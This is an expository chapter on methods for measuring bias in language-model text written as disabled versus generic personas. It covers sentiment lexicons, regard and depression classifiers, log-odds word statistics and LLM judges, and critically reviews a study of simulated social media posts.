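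Suppose a generic persona writes a post with 20 emotion-linked words, 2 of them sad, so its sadness share is 10%. A blind persona writes the same post but mentions blindness three times. If "blindness" is tagged as sad, the post now has 5 sad words out of 23, and its sadness share rises to about 22%, even though the events and mood are the same. The shares of the other emotions fall because the total is larger. If 6 of the original 20 words were joyful, joy falls from 30% to 26%, even though the number of joyful words is the same.

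The two posts do differ in topic, since only the second talks about blindness. But a reader told that a model writes sadder posts for blind people will imagine gloomier posts, and the calculation gives no reason to believe that they are gloomier. Bombieri and colleagues report more sadness and less joy for the disabled personas in all three of their models, and label words alone could produce a gap in that direction. Recounting the same posts without those words would show how much of the gap they explain.

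The effect probably varies by condition. "Autism" and "deafness" are missing from the filtered list of words typical of disabled personas, even though the posts by autistic and deaf personas almost certainly used them. This is most likely because EmoLex has no emotion tags for those two words. If so, the lexicon alone would make a blind persona look sadder than a deaf one.

### Regard and the depression classifier

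A trained classifier assigns a category to a whole text. It learns to do this from examples that people labelled, and it has no list of word scores that anyone can look up.

Regard, which Emily Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant to measure how a text portrays a group rather than how pleasant its language is. Their classifier labels a text as positive, negative, neutral or "other", which covers mixed portrayals. Regard and sentiment can easily differ. "The flood was horrible, and the deaf engineer got everyone out" describes something bad but portrays the engineer well. "My train was cancelled again and I'm furious" is negative in sentiment but doesn't demean anyone, whoever wrote it.

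Li and colleagues used both measures to avoid relying on sentiment alone. For the 82 texts per model whose prompts named a disability but no gender or social class, VADER gave GPT-4 a slightly higher average than GPT-3.5 (0.70 against 0.65), but regard gave GPT-4 fewer positive labels (45 against 54). With so few texts, the regard gap could be due to chance. Still, if a researcher had used only one measure, the choice of measure would have determined which model seemed kinder.

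Regard is a weak test for inspiration narratives because a classifier that sorts portrayals into positive and negative has no category for condescension. A sentence that praises a blind man for making toast is condescending, but it still speaks highly of him. In a first-person post, it is also unclear whose attitude the label describes, since the simulated speaker is talking about themselves.

Bombieri and colleagues used the depression classifier that performed best in Detecting Signs of Depression from Social Media Text, a shared task at the 2022 LT-EDI workshop. In a shared task, teams compete to build systems for the same problem and data. The classifier labels each post "no depression", "moderate depression" or "severe depression", and the researchers report the proportion of posts with each label. The labels describe signs of depression in a text and are not diagnoses, since someone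 with severe depression can write a post that shows no signs of it.

Label words seem to be less of a problem for this classifier. An earlier paper from the same project, *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2025), reports that the classifier found no depression in any of GPT-4o-mini's posts, including those written as a person with depression. Those posts presumably mentioned depression, so the word alone did not cause the classifier to detect it.

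The classifier may also miss depression that a post describes. Bombieri and colleagues print a Mixtral post, written as a person with depression, that describes days when it is hard to get out of bed and sudden waves of hopelessness. Yet only one of Mixtral's 360 posts received even the moderate label. Unless the printed post is that one, the classifier detected no depression in it. A system developed for human social media posts may recognise depression partly by the way distressed people write, and the Mixtral post reads like a leaflet. If so, the result shows that the model does not sound like a depressed person, but it does not show that the model leaves depression out.

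### Tools that mark down a mention of disability

In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) tested whether disability terms affect the scores given by six common tools: four sentiment tools (VADER, TextBlob, Google's Cloud Natural Language service and DistilBERT) and two versions of Toxic-BERT, which estimates how abusive a text is. For example, TextBlob scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" at −0.50.

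To find out whether the cause was the tools or the gloomy content of conversations about disability, the researchers collected posts and comments from Reddit's disability forum, along with tweets containing "disability" or "disabled". They then replaced those two words with other terms and kept the rest of each sentence. The clinical terms were "autism spectrum disorder", "attention deficit disorder", "depression", "hearing loss" and "visual impairment". The everyday terms were "autistic", "deaf", "blind", "physically handicapped" and "mentally handicapped". For comparison they inserted words for people without disabilities, such as "neurotypical", and common adjectives such as "new" and "big". The average scores over 4,201 sentences were:

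| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Non-disabled terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VADER | −0.27 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Google | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| TextBlob | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| DistilBERT | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.12 |
| Toxic-BERT, original | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

On the two toxicity tools, a higher score means more toxic text. Sentences with no group term scored neutral, so the surrounding conversation was not the main reason for the low scores.

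Venkit and colleagues also wrote ten sentence templates, such as "I have a ___ friend", and filled them in to make a reusable test set of 1,920 sentences. On average, a clinical term lowered VADER's score by 0.25 and an everyday term lowered it by 0.05. TextBlob's score did not change for clinical terms and fell by 0.21 for everyday ones. Whether "a person with a visual impairment" is scored as more or less negative than "a blind person" could therefore depend on which program is used.

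Their conclusion that all the tools show significant bias is a little too sweeping. For Google's service, scores on the template sentences dropped by 0.04 with clinical terms and 0.05 with ordinary adjectives, which is little evidence of a problem specific to disability. They also attribute the bias to associations that models pick up in training. That may be right for DistilBERT, but VADER had no training of that sort. Its ratings come from people who saw words in isolation, and most people would rate clinical terms such as "disorder", "loss" and "depression" as negative. Rating the word "depression" as negative is different from judging depressed people negatively, but VADER can't distinguish the two, so it distorts a researcher's measurement of tone just as a bias learned in training would.

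For studies of simulated people, the direction of the error matters most. These tools mostly score texts that mention disability too negatively. A finding that a disabled persona's posts are very positive is therefore fairly safe from this objection, since the bias worked against it. But if the posts score as sadder or less positive than a generic person's, the tool may have produced some or all of the difference.

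### The case for counting words anyway

Hutto and Gilbert defend word lists, despite these faults, because anyone can inspect them. VADER's ratings and rules are open, and it takes a fraction of a second to process a collection that could take some of its competitors minutes or hours. A given version also always returns the same score for the same text. Bombieri and colleagues similarly defend EmoLex as a consistent way to compare emotional vocabulary across collections.

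The label-word problem is visible only because researchers can look up a word in the lexicon and see how the program treats it. With a trained classifier, a researcher may notice that scores drop when a text mentions blindness but will struggle to say why, and cannot fix it by deleting an entry. But Mohammad and Turney warned that the emotion of a sentence is not simply the sum of its words' emotions, and they offered EmoLex as a component of larger systems.

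So it is reasonable to keep the word counts and correct them. The simplest correction is to mask the label words, either by removing them before scoring or by replacing them with a placeholder that has no rating. In the worked example above, masking lowers the sadness share from 22% back to 10%. Li and colleagues did something similar when prompting the models, telling them to describe themselves without stating outright who they were. The researcher has to fix the list of masked words in advance, because no clear boundary separates label words from other related words. "Blindness" clearly belongs on the list and "cane" probably does, but "isolated" does not. For a persona with depression, masking "depression" is easy to justify, but masking "sadness" would remove the emotion being studied. Publishing the scores with and without masking lets readers see how much the choice affects the results.

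Venkit and colleagues' substitution method can also help calibrate the scoring tool. A researcher adds "I'm blind" to the introduction of each post by the generic persona and scores the posts again. Any change comes from the tool's response to those words, because the rest of the text is identical. If the sadness share rises by three percentage points in this test and the real gap between the personas is four, only one point of the gap remains to be explained.

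A cleaner word list would help a little. The corrected version of the NRC lexicon has 5,916 entries, and its editors tried to remove tags that make no sense in most contexts. Researchers would still need to check it for label words.

Classifiers that take context into account can in principle handle "not happy" and mentions of a white cane, but they may be no less biased against disability. DistilBERT, which processes whole sentences, gave disability terms the lowest scores of the four sentiment tools that Venkit and colleagues tested, well below VADER's. Newer models may do better, but researchers should run the "I'm blind" check on them before trusting the results.

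Human raters are slow and expensive, but a study needs them for only a sample of posts. Rating about a hundred random posts from each persona would show whether the automatic scores match what people perceive. Hutto and Gilbert's procedure is a good model, since they tested their raters' reading comprehension, trained them on examples with known answers and averaged 20 judgements per text. Raters can also give a post a lower score because it mentions disability, or feel sorry for the writer, so the study should mask disability labels wherever the text still makes sense without them. Some of the raters should be disabled people.

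## Finding the words, themes and style that differ

Two sets of posts can have the same sentiment score but be about quite different things. To find out what a simulated blind person writes about, researchers often count every word in the posts by the disabled and generic personas and look for distinctive words, meaning those that one side uses significantly more. This method needs no word list drawn up beforehand, so it can reveal differences that no one thought to look for, but it is hard to decide which of them to take seriously.

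### Why simple counts mislead

The usual method comes from political science. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) looked for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans, using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000 as their running example.

Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's gave a useless ranking, with "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one, because the rates of very common words vary most in absolute terms. Ratios of odds, where a word's odds are its uses divided by the uses of all other words, can instead overrate rare words. Republicans had 5.4 times the Democrats' odds of using a form of "baby", but the uninformative word "April" had a higher ratio, 7.4. A rare word can produce an extreme ratio from a handful of uses, and a word that only one party uses has an infinite ratio.

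### The log-odds z-score

Monroe and colleagues kept the ratio but divided it by its own uncertainty. For a word *w*, let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be its counts in the two collections, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the total number of words in each. The difference in log-odds is:

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_1+\alpha_w}{n_1+\alpha_0-y_1-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_2+\alpha_w}{n_2+\alpha_0-y_2-\alpha_w}$$

Its variance is approximately:

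$$\sigma_w^2 \approx \frac{1}{y_1+\alpha_w}+\frac{1}{y_2+\alpha_w}$$

The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error:

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sigma_w}$$

The α terms are the prior, which works like imaginary uses that the researcher adds to both collections, with α_w for this word and α₀ for all words together. By convention, a word counts as distinctive of the first collection if *z* is above 1.96 and of the second if *z* is below −1.96.

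Suppose "coffee" appears 20 times in 256,600 tokens by disabled personas and 45 times in 192,600 tokens by generic ones. These counts are invented, but the totals are close to those of the 2026 experiment with its three models pooled. With a prior too small to matter, the log-odds are −9.46 and −8.36. The difference is −1.10, so the disabled personas' odds of using the word are a third of the generic personas'. The standard error is √(1/20 + 1/45), or 0.27, and *z* is about −4.1.

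If the disabled personas use a word three times and the generic personas never use it, the raw ratio is infinite. With α_w at 0.01, the log-odds difference is large, at 5.4, but its standard error is 10, so *z* is only about 0.5 and the word stays off the list.

Monroe and colleagues recommend a more informative prior, in which α_w is proportional to how common the word is in a wider body of text. This pulls the word's estimated rates in the two collections towards the same value, so only well-supported differences remain. In the Senate speeches, this prior removed "you", "not" and "of" from the top Republican words and brought in "infant" and "brain".

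The strength of the prior can change z-scores considerably. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), which examines stories that language models wrote about caste and religion, uses the full word counts of all the stories combined as its prior. Doing the same with the two collections in the "coffee" example would set α_w at 65 and α₀ at 449,200, and *z* would shrink from −4.1 to −2.4. Studies should therefore report the prior along with the z-scores.

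### How many distinctive words are flukes

Even if two personas did not differ, about one z-score in twenty would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96. Testing 5,000 words would then produce about 250 false discoveries, 125 on each persona's list, or somewhat fewer in practice because very rare words can almost never reach the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For 5,000 words, it raises the threshold to about 4.4, and "coffee" would no longer qualify. A less strict option is to limit the expected share of false discoveries on the list.

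The formula also treats every word as an independent draw, but a word used once in a post is likely to appear again. A post about a guide dog, for example, may mention the dog eight times. This repetition, like the similarity of posts from the same prompt, makes the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

One quick check is to split the generic persona's posts randomly into two halves and compare them. Any word that passes the threshold is a false alarm. This catches false alarms caused by words clumping within posts, but not those caused by peculiarities of the prompt, which both halves share. Monroe and colleagues did something similar with speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where the parties had no reason to differ. A stricter version of their model, which sets most differences to exactly zero, left only a handful of tiny ones.

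Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. They added a sentence about the student to some prompts, such as "The student has a learning disability designation." To rule out words that differed by chance, they required a word to score above 1.96, occur at least 30 times and be significant for more than one model. They also repeated the analysis with fewer essays. About 90% of the top 20 words were significant with 300 essays, and all of them were with 600.

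Their comparison of two essay topics is less reassuring. For labels concerning achievement, learning needs or motivation, the top words for the two topics overlapped by 63–72%. For race and gender the overlap was only 24–38%, although some of the mismatches were near-synonyms. A word list from a single task may therefore depend a good deal on the task. Tan and colleagues found that feedback for students labelled by race, language or disability often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. This finding is about how models respond to disabled students, not how they write when simulating them.

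### From senators to simulated people

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues adapted this method to test language models for stereotypes. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 combinations of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. Each model wrote 15 texts for each of six prompts per combination, for a total of 2,700 texts across both models. The study did not include disability, but the method extends to it easily.

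For a combination such as "Asian woman", a word counted only if it was significant against both the White personas and the male personas. A study of blindness could likewise count only words that distinguish the blind persona from both "a person" and "a sighted person". That would remove many chance findings.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' texts with human ones. These came from an earlier study in which Black and White Americans described themselves, both as they were and as if they were of the other race. The researchers measured the percentage of words in each text that appeared in published lists of stereotypes about Black and White people. The models' texts had a higher percentage of these words than the human texts.

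However, the models used only the listed words that sound harmless or flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy" or "violent". The human-written texts contained a wider range of the listed words. GPT-3.5 used more words from the Black stereotype list when posing as a White person than when posing as a Black person, so such a list may not capture what matters in these texts.

The distinctive words were more revealing. "Strength" and "resilience" distinguished the portrayals of Black women, "petite" and "delicate" distinguished those of Asian women, and "culture", "heritage" and "proud" recurred for several non-White groups. VADER rated none of the top words in the main results as negative, and the texts averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5, so a sentiment score would not have shown a problem with these portrayals.

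Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise can still do harm. Repeatedly describing Black women as resilient makes the hardship they are supposed to withstand look normal, and other researchers have linked the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. Even a word that contradicts a stereotype can single a group out. GPT-3.5 used "independent" distinctively for women, which suggests that independence needs pointing out only in women.

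These interpretations rest on what social scientists have written about each group. A high z-score means only that a word is more common. The same statistical test picked out "resilience" and, for White personas, "blue" and "freckles". A researcher studying disability would have to make the connection to stereotypes anew, using research about disabled people.

### Classifiers and Jensen–Shannon divergence

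Another approach is to train a classifier to predict which persona produced a text, then look at the words it relies on most. Cheng and colleagues did this with support vector machines, which add up a weight for each word. After removing pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, the researchers trained the classifiers on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4's texts and 92% for GPT-3.5's.

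Those figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Each classifier separated one group from all the others. Unless the researchers balanced the two sides, a classifier for one of 15 equally large groups could be right 93% of the time by always predicting "no". With equal numbers of disabled and generic posts, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a high score would be more informative.

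Monroe and colleagues object to classifiers on principle. A senator's party influences their choice of words, so predicting the party from the words gets the process backwards. The party is also already known, as the persona is here. This is a good argument against ranking words by a classifier's weights, but a classifier is still a good way to test whether the two sets of posts can be told apart at all once the obvious labels are removed.

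Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions of words are. If a word makes up a share *p* of one collection and *q* of the other, and *m* is the average of the two, the word contributes:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(p\log_2\frac{p}{m}+q\log_2\frac{q}{m}\right)$$

The contributions of all words add up to 0 if the two collections use every word at the same rate, and to 1 if they have no words in common. The researcher then ranks words by their contributions. The measure depends only on each word's share of the text, not on the amount of text. If "coffee" appeared 4 and 9 times in collections a fifth of the size, its contribution would stay the same, but its z-score would fall from −4.1 to −1.8 and no longer be significant.

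In *Marked Personas*, the top words from all three methods overlapped substantially. Cheng and colleagues suspect this was because all the texts came from similar prompts, so the methods may not agree as closely on other texts.

### Sorting words into themes

A list of 150 words is hard to summarise, so researchers group the words by theme. Bombieri and colleagues gave their distinctive words to GPT-4o-mini and let it choose and name up to ten themes. They then corrected assignments that looked wrong. They preferred a language model to older clustering techniques because it draws on the meanings of words and produces readable labels.

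The weakness is that the model saw the words without the posts, and manual correction evidently did not catch every mistake. The theme "Work and Career", on the generic personas' list, includes "hit", and its three most distinctive words are "wait", "status" and "relevant", none of which is clearly about work. "Status" probably echoes the prompt that mentions "your status". "Nature and Beauty" includes "dove", which in a chatty post more likely means that someone dove into a new book.

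Bombieri and colleagues kept only words that EmoLex links to an emotion before identifying themes, so their themes describe emotional vocabulary. A subject that is common in the posts could be missing from the themes if people discuss it in neutral words.

The number of words assigned to a theme also doesn't show how much of the text is about it. Ten rare words for food may account for less text than the single word "work". It is safer to read a sample of sentences containing each distinctive word before assigning it to a theme, and then to count the posts in which the theme appears.

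### Using a language model as a judge

An LLM judge reads a whole post and applies a coding scheme, rather than sorting isolated words. The researcher writes a question such as "Does the writer mention paid work?", defines what counts, and has the judge answer it for every post. A judge can recognise that "my shift starts at six" is about work even though it contains no obvious work word. Several studies of model-written stories about disabled characters use LLM judges.

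Their error rates can be substantial. In the 2026 experiment, Mixtral was right 78% of the time when identifying Reddit posts in which disabled people write about themselves in the first person. Three people then reviewed the posts. On a trial batch of 50, their agreement was 0.875 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A judge that makes errors at the same rate for both personas will understate the gap between them. Suppose 50% of generic posts and 20% of disabled posts mention paid work, and the judge is right 78% of the time whether or not a post mentions it. The measured rates would be 50% and 33%, so a true gap of 30 percentage points would shrink to 17.

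Unequal errors are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. A judge that associates disability with inspiration may code a blind person's ordinary post about a morning run as a story of overcoming. If it does this for 15% of ordinary posts by disabled personas and 5% of those by generic ones, the study will find a ten-point difference between two sets of entirely ordinary posts. Human coders should check a sample from each persona, and the study should report the judge's error rate for each. Masking the disability labels also helps.

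### Separating style from topic

Writers can differ in style even when they write about the same topic. Style includes the choice between "I" and "we", how often a writer negates, whether they use contractions, and how long and how concrete their sentences are. These features mostly depend on small, common words, which analysts often delete as "stop words" before they begin. Monroe and colleagues warn against this because in a debate on abortion the word "her" has political content.

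The log-odds method can detect differences in style if function words are kept in the text. *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, a textbook chapter, describes its use on 900,000 restaurant reviews. One-star reviews used more negation, more past-tense verbs, and more "we" and "us", while five-star reviews used "you" to address the reader and had more words such as "very" and "every". These words don't name a topic, but they show that unhappy customers tend to tell a story about what happened to their group.

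*Marked Personas* reports similar patterns. The words that set GPT-4's White personas apart include "or", "could", "might" and "vary". Perhaps GPT-4 tended to list the ways a White person might look but gave other groups a fixed appearance. Negating words such as "not" and "neither" distinguished nonbinary personas, though Cheng and colleagues point out that the label "nonbinary" itself begins with a negation. A simulated blind person who writes "I can't see the screen" likewise uses a negation because of the topic, so more frequent negation in disabled personas would not necessarily mean a more negative style.

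Tan and colleagues coded what a comment was about, how it judged the writing and how it addressed the student as separate features. This is sensible, but they had already removed stop words, which normally include most of the pronouns and many of the auxiliary verbs that show how a comment addresses someone.

Contractions are a quick sign of informality if the software keeps the apostrophes. When Bombieri and colleagues compared simulated posts with Reddit posts, "wont" appeared among the distinctive emotional words. It is almost certainly "won't" without the apostrophe, and it probably passed the emotion filter because EmoLex contains the old word "wont", meaning a habit.

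Length needs particular care because it affects every other count, and the disabled personas in the 2026 experiment wrote longer posts. If both personas opened each of their 1,080 posts with a single "hello", the word would make up a smaller share of the longer posts and have a z-score of −6.7. The method would then list "hello" as highly distinctive of the generic persona, although both personas use it the same way. Reporting the percentage of posts that contain each word would expose the error, because the figure would be 100% for both.

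### Do stereotypes make language more abstract?

Social psychologists have proposed that people describe behaviour in more abstract terms when it fits their stereotype of a group, and in more concrete terms when it doesn't. This is called linguistic expectancy bias. Someone who expects Germans to be punctual might say "Karl is punctual" when Karl arrives on time, which turns one event into a lasting trait. When he is late, they might say "Karl missed the 8:15 train", which treats the lateness as an exception.

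In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) tested whether language models show this pattern and whether a persona changes it. They collected stereotypes from 867 comments in a Reddit thread that asked people which stereotype was completely true of them. This gave 710 pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "German" and "always on time". Nationality was the most common kind of group, and a few pairs concerned ability.

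Six open-weight models, three Llama and three Qwen, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, then wrote a short text about a person from the group who had the stereotypical attribute, its negation or a random attribute. The models wrote as an AI assistant or as one of 11 personas, seven political (such as "a conservative" or "an anarchist") and four generational (such as "a Millennial"). None of the personas was disabled, and the models described someone else rather than the persona they were playing.

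The researchers measured abstraction in three ways:

- For concreteness, they averaged published ratings of words and phrases from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete).
- For specificity, they used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A noun scored higher the further down the hierarchy it stood, as "poodle" stands below "dog", and an adjective scored higher the fewer related words it had. This scale also ran from 1 to 5.
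- For negation, they divided the number of negating words by the length of the text, because earlier research had found that people negate more when someone defies a stereotype.

The theory predicts lower values on all three measures for the stereotypical attribute. When the models wrote as an AI assistant, the values hardly changed. Concreteness averaged 3.06 for Llama and 2.92 for Qwen, and specificity averaged 2.14 and 2.10. Negation appeared almost only where the prompt contained a negation. Some differences in concreteness between the stereotypical and negated attributes were statistically significant, but in opposite directions. The smallest Llama model became more concrete when the prompt negated the stereotype, as the theory predicts, while all three Qwen models became less concrete.

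Personas made little difference either. Models wrote slightly less concretely with political personas than as the assistant, and about as concretely or slightly more concretely with generational ones. For stereotypical attributes, the largest shift was 0.24 points, when the largest Llama model wrote as a libertarian. That model's Millennial persona described Millennials no more concretely (3.02) than it described other generations (3.03 to 3.07), although people are supposed to describe their own group in less stereotyped terms.

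The personas changed the wording. The researchers compared 720 texts by hand, rating their similarity to the assistant's version from 1 (different) to 5 (the same). The persona texts averaged 2.7 for stereotypical attributes and 2.3 for random ones. So a persona can change what a text says while barely changing its level of abstraction. The tone was positive throughout, and "resilience to hardship" recurred in texts about marginalised groups.

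Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts are abstract enough to convey stereotyped descriptions, whatever the attribute or persona. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion, because the theory is about a contrast between expected and unexpected behaviour, and they found no consistent contrast. The remaining evidence is the overall level of abstraction, which they compared with that of Reddit comments, where concreteness was 3.35 and specificity was 2.09. The models' texts were less concrete than the comments but equally specific. (The paper puts Qwen's shortfall in concreteness at 1.21 points, but the averages it reports differ by only 0.43.) A commenter confessing to a habit will naturally mention more tangible things than a model writing a character sketch, whether or not the sketch is stereotyped.

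Concreteness also depends on topic. A simulated blind person writing about accessibility will score as more abstract than a generic person writing about espresso, even if neither text generalises about anyone. To use the measure on disability, a researcher would have to give both personas the same narrow subject, such as a late parcel, and check whether the disabled persona still favours words like "journey" and "challenge".

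## Social media posts written as a disabled person and as a generic person

The second half of *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* is the most direct test of whether language models write differently when they pose as disabled people. Bombieri and colleagues asked three models to write social media posts as disabled and generic personas, then compared the two sets for sentiment, emotion, signs of depression and distinctive words. In their preliminary 2025 paper, they used only disabled personas and named a comparison with the general population as future work.

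### The prompts and the models

Every prompt had the same two parts. It told the model to imagine being a given person, then asked for a social media post in which that person introduces themselves and does one more thing, called the activity. The disabled personas were "a person with a disability" and people with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and depression. The generic persona was "a person". Five activities were the same for both sides:

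- sharing the emotions the writer felt that day
- sharing the day's thoughts
- sharing the day's activities
- asking the community a question or a suggestion
- commenting on the day's events

The sixth activity was different. Disabled personas shared experiences related to "your disability", and generic ones shared experiences related to "your status".

Each model answered each of the 36 disabled prompts ten times and each of the six generic prompts 60 times, which gave 360 disabled and 360 generic posts per model, or 2,160 across all models. For each activity, each model wrote 60 disabled and 60 generic posts.

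The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B. Bombieri and colleagues paid for access to the first two and ran Mixtral themselves, compressed to store each of the model's numbers in 4 bits. None of the prompts included example posts or details about the person's life.

### Mostly cheerful, with small shifts in emotion

VADER classified nearly every post as positive, whether the model was writing as a disabled person or a generic person. For the disabled personas, GPT-4o-mini wrote 359 positive posts out of 360, and Gemini, the least positive of the three models, wrote 347.

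The depression classifier also found very little depression in either set of posts, except in those Gemini wrote as a person with depression. It gave the label "moderate depression" to 4.17% of the posts Gemini wrote as a disabled person (15 of 360). Bombieri and colleagues call such rates very low in their preliminary paper and note that the label occurred only when a model posed as a person with depression. Gemini wrote just 60 posts as that persona, so a quarter of them received the label. For the same persona, the classifier gave the label to one of Mixtral's 60 posts and none of GPT-4o-mini's.

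Emotion shares differed more often. The table shows how they changed from the generic persona to the disabled ones. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Emotion | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | lower | lower | lower |
| Anticipation | lower | lower | lower |
| Sadness | higher | higher | higher |
| Anger | higher | higher | – |
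| Fear | – | higher | higher |
| Disgust | lower | higher | higher |
| Surprise | lower | – | lower |
| Trust | higher | higher | – |

Of the 24 comparisons, 20 were significant, but only three emotions changed in the same direction across all three models. Posts written as a disabled person expressed less joy, less anticipation and more sadness. Disgust moved in opposite directions in different models. Bombieri and colleagues conclude that the models associate disability with a more negative tone, and they list the rise in trust and Gemini's drop in disgust as the exceptions.

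The sizes of these differences matter more than their number. Bombieri and colleagues show the sizes in bar charts and discuss only direction and significance, though they describe the overall distributions as broadly similar. With 360 posts in each group, a t-test reaches significance once the averages differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, a gap too small for anyone to notice reliably by reading one post from each group.

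### Accessibility on one side, hiking on the other

The two sets of posts differ much more clearly in their distinctive words than in their emotion shares. Bombieri and colleagues sorted the emotion-linked words into ten themes for each type of persona. The themes for disabled personas included "Inclusion and Accessibility", "Strength and Resilience" and "Support and Advocacy", while those for generic personas included "Adventure and Exploration", "Food and Dining" and "Work and Career".

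The paper's appendices list all the distinctive words, including those that EmoLex doesn't link to an emotion. The next table groups some of them by subject and gives their z-scores. It separates words that pass the stricter Bonferroni threshold of 4.4 from those that pass only the usual 1.96.

| Subject | More typical of | z above 4.4 | z between 1.96 and 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and access | disabled | accessibility 11.5, inclusion 9.3, barriers 5.5, advocating 4.8 | advocate 4.1, stigma 2.8 |
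| Difficulty | disabled | challenges 7.5, struggling 5.6, frustrating 4.5 | isolated 3.6, frustration 3.4 |
| Strength and pride | disabled | proud 5.9 | strength 3.2, victory 3.0, overcome 2.8, resilience 2.2 |
| Outdoors | generic | hiking 8.6, adventures 5.7, sunset 4.7 | travel 4.2, mountains 3.1 |
| Food and drink | generic | sourdough 6.7, recipes 5.7, coffee 5.3 | delicious 4.3, dinner 2.9 |
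| Hobbies | generic | photography 7.0, book 6.5 | yoga 3.3 |
| Work | generic | project 5.2 | profession 3.7, work 3.7, deadlines 3.0, career 2.3 |
| Growth and inspiration | generic | gratitude 7.5, growth 4.8, inspiration 4.7 | inspire 4.2, accomplishment 2.3 |

Words about access and inclusion are the strongest evidence of a change in topic, while words about heroism are weaker evidence. "Proud" easily meets the stricter threshold, but "strength", "victory" and "overcome" do not. "Resilience", which is prominent in the paper's conclusions, barely meets the lower threshold.

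Surprisingly, the last row shows that "inspiration", "inspire", "growth" and "gratitude" are all more typical of the *generic* persona. The models seem to write in a motivational tone whoever they are posing as, so such words in a blind persona's post are not evidence of special treatment. Bombieri and colleagues note that the generic posts are often stereotyped and unrealistic.

The two sets of posts also describe different kinds of problems. The generic persona is "anxious", "sluggish" or "messy" and uses the hashtag #sourdoughfail, while the disabled personas write about frustration, barriers and isolation.

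Bombieri and colleagues looked up the emotions that EmoLex assigns to each distinctive word in the two lists. Of the emotion tags on the disabled personas' words, 39.05% were negative, compared with 20.76% on the generic persona's words. The lists contain only 78 and 106 words, and the percentages don't reflect how often each word was used, so a word that appears in a few posts can count as much as one that appears in hundreds.

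Some of the negative tags probably belong to words that name a condition. Eight of the 78 words are "depression" and the seven in the theme "Disability and Impairments", such as "blindness" and "palsy". If every word has the same number of tags and all the tags on those eight are negative, removing those words would lower the figure from 39% to about 32%, still well above 21%. The remaining words include "struggle", "loss", "stigma" and "isolation", which the prompts did not mention.

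Bombieri and colleagues add that highly positive words such as "proud" and "victory" appear in contexts closely tied to negative ones. That may be true, but a word list doesn't show the contexts in which its words appear. Showing this would require counting how often the positive and negative words occur together in the same sentence or post.

### Work, leisure and a finding stated backwards

The paper's abstract states that career and entertainment are disproportionately associated with non-disabled people. Two sentences in the results say the opposite. One refers to reduced use of work and leisure words in the generic posts, and the other reports that the models talk more about work and everyday pleasures when posing as disabled people. Both must be slips, because the word lists and sample posts support the abstract.

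The evidence is better for leisure than for work. In the three generic posts the paper prints, the writers do yoga, hike, visit a museum, meet friends at a café and cook pasta. Only one does paid work, a few hours on a freelance project.

The top words in the "Work and Career" theme are not clearly about work. "Wait" most likely comes from "can't wait", since the full list also includes "cant". "Profession" looks like a work word, but it may often be part of a blank that the model left for the user to fill in. The generic list also includes "insert", "eg", "your" and run-together strings such as "hobbyinterest", which suggests that some posts contained instructions like "insert your profession" in place of a detail. "Hiking" and "photography" might sometimes be examples inside such blanks, although two of the three sample posts describe a hike.

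The remaining words are "project", "work", "deadlines", "colleague", "engineer", "software" and "marketing". Together they make it likely that the generic persona talks about work more often, but only "project" has a high z-score.

The disabled personas still mention jobs, though at a lower rate. "Colleagues", "freelance" and "projects" are among the words that distinguish their posts from real Reddit posts.

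Words about parenthood show a similar contrast, which Bombieri and colleagues do not discuss. "Parent", "parenthood", "parenting" and the hashtag #momlife are distinctive of the generic persona. It would be a notable omission if the simulated disabled person seldom had children, but the contrast may come from the prompt about "your status", since being a parent is one way to interpret "status".

### How the posts are written

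"I" is the most distinctive word of the disabled personas, with a z-score of 14.4, and "I'm" is the most distinctive word of the generic one, at 12.3. Part of this contrast is a difference in formality between "I am" and "I'm", because the software dropped apostrophes and counted "im" as a separate word, and "am" is also on the disabled personas' list. "My" (11.4) and "me" (4.6) are better evidence that the disabled personas refer to themselves more.

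"Sincerely" (4.8) also points to a more formal style, and may mean that some disabled personas sign their posts like letters. The generic persona uses "super", "wow" and "guys" more often. But the disabled personas' list also includes the informal contractions "doesn't", "isn't" and "you're". The lists pool all three models, so a single model could be responsible for much of the formality.

"Hey" (6.7) also seems to reflect the generic persona's informality, but, as with "hello", the difference in length could explain it.

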